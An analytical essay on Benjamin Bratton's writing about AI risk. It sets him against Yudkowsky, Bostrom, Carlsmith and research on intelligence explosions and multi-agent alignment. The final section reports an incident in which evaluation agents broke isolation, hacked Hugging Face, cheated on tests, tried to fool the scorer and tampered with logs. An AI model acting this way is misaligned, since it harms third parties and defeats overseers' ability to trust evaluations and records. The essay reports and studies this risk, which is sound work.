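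Bargaining covers both policy and alignment. Bargainers believe they can steer AI with laws, ethics boards, public consultation and shared human values. Bratton replies that this might work if AI were just another tool, but if it is a new phase in the evolution of intelligence, taming it through policy is "at best, aspirational". States could govern nuclear weapons by treaty because they knew what the weapons would do, but nobody yet knows what AI will do, or even quite what it is, so regulation will have unintended effects. Bratton also doubts that today's governments will be in charge, and thinks AI may overhaul or absorb them.

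Bratton criticises the alignment project most harshly. He says it takes it on faith that human values are obvious, discoverable and universal. Its ideal, he says, is a machine that behaves as an obsequious copy of its user.

The nuclear comparison is fair as a warning about clumsy rules. But not knowing what a powerful technology will do is also a reason to slow it down, and leaving it alone will have unintended effects too. Bratton points out that controlling AI companies is not the same as controlling AI in the long run. In the short run, though, the companies decide what to train and release, so controlling them would achieve a good deal.

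Bratton uses "depression" for the belief that catastrophe is coming and that it may be too late to stop it. His main targets are the "doomers", who expect AI to cause human extinction, though he also includes academics and officials who see AI as a threat to their own authority. He thinks doomers take some satisfaction in competing to describe the worst outcome, and that their story appeals to people in the AI industry because the power to end the world would make them very important. He notices that the same people, or the same audiences, can swing from expecting AI to save them to expecting an apocalypse, treating the future as settled in both cases.

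Acceptance is the view that machine intelligence was always going to appear, given enough computers, data and knowledge of the brain. This stage is closest to Bratton's own outlook, but he distrusts it too, because believing the outcome was inevitable comforts people and relieves them of responsibility for what they do next.

### Malevolent or indifferent

Bratton writes that the depressed are waiting for an "inevitable superintelligence, malevolent and human-obsessed", which will check whether each of them carries the mark of the beast. This satire has one real target, Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment Bratton mentions in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. But it misdescribes the main argument that AI could cause human extinction.

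Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, set out that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the book's website, that a superintelligence would leave people nothing unless it cared about them in just the right way. An AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They use these examples to illustrate how easily a little caring could go wrong, and they expect the real outcome to be stranger.

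In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI "truly indifferent" to life on Earth would destroy it, partly because the biosphere contains energy the AI could use for something else. Bratton described the same danger in 2015, but without this general reason for an AI to seize resources.

The book appeared after Bratton's essay, but its argument was already old when he wrote. Econlib (2016) had published a list of Yudkowsky's premises, including that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Bratton himself had retold the story of the paperclip maximiser nine years before the essay. In 2024 he ridiculed a view that he had once made a point of correcting, and did not answer the better argument that an AI could hurt people without hating them.

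Yudkowsky and Soares also share Bratton's doubt that human values are obvious or easy to install in an AI. They think that listing every human preference and giving each the correct weight would be "a ridiculously doomed endeavor". An AI that reliably did what people meant would be easier to build, they say, but is still far beyond current techniques. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

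Bratton has a better case when he says that doomers treat catastrophe as inevitable. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in 2022 a co-founder of MIRI announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". This is a strong example of what Bratton calls Depression. But MIRI's research leaders have also made a conditional forecast, putting the chance of extinction upward of 90% if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. People who think governments could still prevent the disaster are bargaining, in Bratton's terms.

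### What Bostrom said about probability

Bratton traces this pessimism to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He says that the original research there "explicitly focused on low-probability catastrophes", but that later believers treated runaway superintelligence as inevitable.

Bostrom's papers do not support the first half of this. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) called estimates of 10 to 20% for this century fairly typical among people who had examined the question. Both figures cover every kind of existential risk, so neither is an estimate for AI. But in 2002 Bostrom also listed ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, in rough order of likelihood, and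 put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after weapons made with nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

Bratton may have been thinking of another of Bostrom's arguments, that the stakes are so high that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention. That argument works for low probabilities, but Bostrom did not say the probability was low. Bratton is right that MIRI's estimate is far higher than these figures.

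### Grief as an argument

Calling a belief a form of grief does not show that it is false. Kübler-Ross developed her stages by talking to dying patients, and a patient who became depressed at the prognosis had usually understood it correctly. If the comparison with AI holds, it gives no reason to think that people who are depressed about AI are mistaken.

Bratton anticipates this objection. He says that his scheme is "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis, that real people move between the stages, and that each stage contains some truth and some self-deception. He also says that AI carries real risks. This is a reasonable defence of the scheme, but a weaker defence of how he uses it. In the passage on Depression, he gives much more space to why people might enjoy predicting extinction than to whether their reasons are good, and he calls his own position "Non-Grief".

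Psychology can explain why people are calm about a danger as easily as why they are alarmed by it. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that researchers neglected existential risk partly because they disliked thinking about a depressing topic. He also warned that films and novels lead people to overestimate dangers that make a good story, such as an invasion by robot warriors, and to underestimate a sudden extinction with no heroes in it. On that account, people should be suspicious of how easily they can imagine a malevolent machine.

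Some people who agree with Bratton about AI's importance do not recognise the grief he describes. Downes (2024), in a note also headed *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, accepts that AI shows intelligence is not unique to humans, but calls this a revolution rather than a trauma.

### Lovelock's calm

Non-Grief means recognising that present AI is very unlikely to be the form that AI eventually takes, and refusing to be either optimistic or pessimistic about it. Bratton draws on the astrobiologist Sara Walker, who treats technology as part of the evolution of life, and on *Novacene*, the last book by James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory. Lovelock wrote that life as we know it may be giving way to electronic forms of intelligence, and was content with that. Bratton concludes from this that humans are neither irrelevant nor replaceable, and that advanced machine intelligence "does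 not suggest our extinction".

Lovelock is an odd source to cite for that conclusion, because if the age of human intelligence is giving way to something else, people may well ask what happens to the humans. Walker's account is no more reassuring, since most species that have evolved are now extinct. Bratton adds that there is no reason to believe the story of intelligence would or should end with us, but it could continue without us.

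Bratton's sentence about extinction comes in a discussion of what the Copernican trauma means, and he may be saying only that losing our special status does not imply that we will die out. That is true and compatible with his 2015 warning. If he meant the sentence as a forecast, he had changed his mind and gave no argument for the change.

The fear of extinction is also not simply an attachment to the human species. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and says that our descendants might stop being biologically human without any catastrophe. He thinks that permanently preventing such a change could even be a catastrophe. He cares whether our successors would have qualities that we have reason to value, and he sees no guarantee that they would. Bratton and Lovelock do not say why we should expect them to.

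### Does alignment research aim at humanlike AI?

Bratton says that alignment tries to make AI as humanlike as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, addressed almost exactly this question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), and answered that they don't need to be very human-like. Carlsmith says the goal is, roughly, AI that follows instructions in safe ways and, above all, turns down opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Its reasons for turning them down need not resemble a person's. Carlsmith compares this with image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

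Carlsmith contrasts the goal of building AI that accepts correction with that of building AI so benevolent that people could safely let it run the universe. The second kind would need almost exactly the right values, because a superintelligence that pursued slightly wrong values hard enough could ruin everything. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI that accepts correction is the better goal for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

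Carlsmith does see some value in human likeness, because people find it harder to predict what an alien mind will do in a new situation. He considers relying on machines that are smarter than us and have strange motives extremely dangerous. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, and should approach those questions in a humanlike way. Other researchers go further. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores using people's innate social and moral drives as a starting point for aligning a hypothetical brain-like AI.

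Bratton's description fits some alignment research and the friendly characters that companies give their chatbots, but not the field's basic aim of safe instruction-following. That aim is very close to what he called lower-case alignment, which he said he supported.

Bratton and Carlsmith still disagree about who should steer the future. Carlsmith wants humans to keep steering, with help from superintelligent machines, while they work out how much authority to give to AI. Bratton distrusts a future that people design around their present wishes, and wants them to let those wishes change in response to what AI reveals. But people would need time to decide which revelations to accept, and they would have it only if the machines did not act before they had decided.

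## Many minds instead of one, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Bratton mocked doomers who expected a single, all-powerful machine. Over the next two years he developed an alternative in which intelligence grows by spreading through a huge number of minds, most of them artificial.

In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in January 2025, Bratton described computing as something the Earth does through humans. He asked the audience to imagine a film of the planet's whole history, in which a shell of satellites sprouts from its surface in the last instant. *Accept All Cookies*, his short book of aphorisms first produced for an exhibition at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, puts the idea more bluntly: "Intelligence is something that a planet does". But a planet that went on computing after its people had died would fit that description just as well.

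Bratton did warn in the talk that complex intelligence, though it helps a species in the short run, may eventually undermine the conditions for its own survival. He didn't single out AI as the cause. His worry about AI was alignment "overfitting", meaning machines that do exactly what people want in every case, and his example was the slot machine. The example is odd because a slot machine serves a gambler's impulse but defeats the gambler's wish to keep the rent money, so it could just as easily illustrate bad alignment.

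In the same talk, Bratton imagined 8 billion humans sharing the world with 80 billion artificial minds at about human level. He asked what would then count as a society, a question he answered more fully a year later.

### Intelligence as a social achievement

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth of intelligence in which each gain speeds the next. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in Science in March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the usual picture of this, a "singularity" in which one machine keeps improving itself, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and all three list an affiliation with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. Google builds the systems they discuss and would have to obey any rules about them, which is a reason to look closely at what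 the three say about policy.

They begin with the evolution of primates, which became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, not as their habitats became more difficult. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know how his work affected the wider economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

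Evans and colleagues think language models continue this sequence, because they learn from what people have written to one another and absorb social intelligence rather than abstract reasoning. This view is a change for Bratton, who wrote in 2017 that intelligence was the making of abstract models.

They conclude that the next leap will come from larger and richer societies of people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). One person may direct many agents, or one AI may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem may split into copies, give each a part of the work and combine the results. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of this future.

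The history is plausible, but it doesn't rule out what people fear. Language and writing spread over thousands of years, whereas an intelligence explosion is frightening because it might take months. The growth of human societies, which required no single mind, has also been a disaster for many other species, as Bratton pointed out in 2015.

In *AGENTWORLD Brief*, a 2026 call for papers, Bratton takes the argument from evolution further. He lists the first complex cells, the first many-celled animals and the first insect colonies, and says that in each case separate living things became parts of a collective. He calls the idea of a single machine racing ahead a "category error" because evolution offers no precedent for it. But a lack of precedent does not make the idea a category error, since the first many-celled animal had no precedent either. His examples can even support the opposite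 conclusion. Cells joined to form animals, and an animal acts as one. If a society of agents became as closely integrated, anyone who got in its way would face a single powerful thing.

### Arguments inside a model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with four ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects. Evans and Agüera y Arcas were on the team.

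The researchers used another AI to search the models' written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions and answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreement and reconciliation. Questions and answers were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model, even after the researchers adjusted for length. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained repeated objections to its own steps, while DeepSeek-V3's proceeded to a wrong answer without any.

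This shows that better reasoners write more like people in conversation, but not that the conversation helps. To test whether it does, Kim and colleagues studied a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or suppressed it while the model attempted 1,024 number puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

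The result is good evidence that this one pattern matters, but weaker evidence that conversation in general does. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, so it may help partly by prompting the model to look for mistakes, as a person working alone might. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the improvement came through checking and the other problem-solving habits they measured. Debate between different points of view is one possible explanation for the rest.

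Their training experiments are more suggestive. They rewarded a small model only for correct answers and proper formatting, and its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost nothing to about 58%. It also began to question and contradict itself, without being rewarded for it. Before this training, they showed some models examples of dialogue and others examples of a single voice solving the same problems. One model reached 40% after the dialogues and 18% after the monologues. With a different model the gap was smaller, 38% against 28% at an early stage. A version of that model shown neither kind of example eventually caught up with the one that had seen dialogues.

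In Science, Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage" on hard problems, which overstates what Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues intervened only in small models, which solved arithmetic puzzles or tried to tell true political headlines from invented ones. For the large models and the hard problems, they analysed statistically which behaviours were associated with correct answers. They also decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

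The experiment provides even less evidence about civilisation, because all the voices come from one network. They have no separate interests, and nobody has to persuade anyone else to accept the result. If a single model can hold a useful argument with itself, a single machine might get some of the benefits of a society without belonging to one, which makes a lone superintelligence slightly more plausible.

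### Who audits the auditors?

Evans and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant method of alignment and compare it to a parent correcting a child. They think the method cannot scale to billions of agents because it involves one teacher and one pupil.

As stated, this objection is weak, because a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes, without training each of a billion agents separately. The objection is stronger if it concerns what agents do to one another. People who rate one answer at a time may never notice that two trading programs, each well behaved on its own, have learned to fix prices together. Bratton hasn't entirely abandoned the comparison to parent and child either. In the Agentworld brief, he imagines training tools that even children could use to raise their own agents.

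Evans and colleagues instead propose institutional alignment, which means governing AI agents through roles, norms and mutual checks, the way human institutions govern people. A courtroom works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury have defined jobs, whoever holds them. In their main example, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm to see whether it disadvantages some groups. A court's AI might check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they say, financial regulators would be sending business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to catch trading platforms that use AI to collude. People would hold some of the roles, and no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

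The hiring audit sounds useful, but it can't replace training each AI well. Evans and colleagues want the government's AI to have values such as transparency, equity and due process. Giving it the role of auditor doesn't guarantee those values, just as a judge can be corrupt. Somebody has to instil them and make sure that the AI really has them, which is the ordinary alignment problem again.

They also argue that fear of a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", but they don't name any of these policies. The 2023 call for a pause concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have covered a billion agents running on such a system as well as a single machine.

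Their argument answers part of Bostrom's, since he expected almost unlimited expansion only from a superintelligence without serious rivals. But several rival AIs might compete for land and energy that people need, and people could be left without enough of either even if no single AI became dominant.

### Diffusionism and Agentworld

On 14 March 2026 Bratton gave a lecture in San Francisco called "The Singularity Will Not Be Singular". Antikythera's announcement of the lecture defined diffusionism as the view that making general machine intelligence cheap and widely available will be overwhelmingly positive in the long run, though disruptive. *Diffusion*, an outline of Antikythera's plans, says the effects will be very good on balance "but also bumpy as hell".

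The argument is partly that wide access to AI would weaken institutions that hold concentrated power, but it also concerns alignment. Bratton's program holds that societies will adapt better through many small experiments than through rules from above, though it accepts that some prohibitions may be necessary. The program also wants to attract investment in the projects it favours, so it has a stake in rapid adoption.

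The same outline warns that the consequences of getting things wrong are "astronomical, perhaps existential". Getting things wrong here means using AI to prop up obsolete systems and so closing off better futures. Bratton's program therefore still linked AI to existential risk, but this risk was very different from the indifferent machine of 2015.

Agentworld is Bratton's name for a society of 8 billion people and perhaps a trillion human-level artificial minds. Antikythera announced lectures on agency and Agentworld in London in July and San Francisco in September. One page of Bratton's brief contains only the lines "P(weird) = high" and "P(doom) = low". P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Bratton gives no number for it and no direct argument that it is low.

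He says more about what would be left for people to do. They would set values, oversee the machines and exercise long-term judgement, and so remain "normatively central but computationally secondary". He adds, "Or, something else?" The doubt is reasonable, because a table near the end of the brief lists a change from "Humans in charge" to "Omnidirectional delegation". He and his co-authors had assured readers in Science that humans remain in the loop, but in the brief he says that agents in institutions may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee their individual decisions.

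In May 2026 Bratton discussed humanity's future role with Daniel Faggella on the podcast The Trajectory. The episode, *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, is part of a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Bratton argued that intelligence is a planetary process and not exclusively human or biological. But he doesn't seem to expect a successor to take over, since in the table in his brief he replaces a "Successor Species Singularity" with a mixture of human and machine intelligence.

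The brief also returns to the 2015 idea of pretence. Bratton says agents present themselves as people because this is easier than teaching people to deal with them any other way. He explains some of the hostility to AI as projection, in which an anxious person imagines the AI is hostile and so wants to kill it first. This explanation may be true of some people, but like the stages of grief, it doesn't address the possibility that an AI could kill people without being hostile.

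Another line in the table recommends finding problems "by encountering them" instead of modelling them in advance to prevent them. This is often a good way to improve a technology, provided people can recover from their mistakes. They could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so the advice is safe only if Bratton is right that the probability of doom is low.

### A million researchers in one company

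*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden acceleration that doesn't need a single great mind. The team includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the research that produces better AI. The better systems would form a larger and faster research workforce, which would improve AI again.

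According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

Whether progress would then accelerate depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance enlarges the automated workforce but also makes the next discovery harder. If *r* is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress,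 it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Many things could prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments use computing power, and if the amount they need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Bratton similarly says in his brief that the growth of every collective intelligence anyone has measured eventually slows, limited by energy and coordination. But he doesn't say how high the limit is, and one far above human ability would offer little reassurance.

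Chan and colleagues also expect many minds, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, and to develop ways to constrain an explosion before one starts. A million artificial researchers working for one company towards one goal are a society only in the sense that an army is. Chan and colleagues add that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others. Such a workforce could therefore overwhelm the institutions that Evans and colleagues hope to build.

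Chan and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI widely could help preserve those checks, which is the best argument for diffusionism. But it would also spread dangerous abilities, and defences may not keep up. They point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and administer vaccines.

### When agents work together

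Mutual checks are also weaker if the agents are too alike. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), including Evans, warned that large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and might therefore make culture more uniform. As a remedy, they suggested having different models debate one another. They also insisted that large models were not intelligent agents and had more in common with markets and bureaucracies. A year later Evans was writing about billions of interacting minds, but he still thought people should stop worrying about a superintelligence.

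In his brief, Bratton warns that agents that share too much will agree too easily, and that the calm of such a monoculture comes just before "correlated failure". Giving copies of one model different jobs does not make them a diverse society, which was also a problem with the ecology of small AIs he imagined in 2022. He wants agents that reason by common rules but understand the world differently. He doesn't say who would make them differ if a few companies supplied most of the models.

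He also describes agents whose behaviour stays predictable while their motives drift from what anyone believes them to be. This scenario is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that Bratton doesn't assume deliberate deception. It fits badly with "P(doom) = low", because an institution that judges agents by how well they perform their roles would have trouble noticing the drift.

In July 2026, after the Science essay appeared, a large group of agents did fail together. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests and had supposedly cut them off from one another. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Two METR staff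 members wrote it with a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

About 700 agents worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the tests. He says they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with the logs.

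This lends some support to Evans and colleagues. The agents were more capable as a group than alone, and the damage can be explained without a single superintelligence. Training that corrects one model at a time may also miss what a group of agents will do, and METR's investigation was the kind of outside check that Evans and colleagues recommend.

But the tests were already a small institution, with candidates, an examiner and a written record. The candidates conferred when they were not supposed to and tried to fool the examiner and alter the record. Having many agents made the attack possible and did not produce a check strong enough to stop it. This is one case, and all the agents worked for one company, so it can't show how a society of rival agents with carefully designed roles would behave. One of the investigators still called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The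 Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The agents broke into another company's systems while trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they hated anyone at Hugging Face. This is much closer to the danger without malice that Bratton described in 2015 than to the malevolent machine he mocked in 2024.
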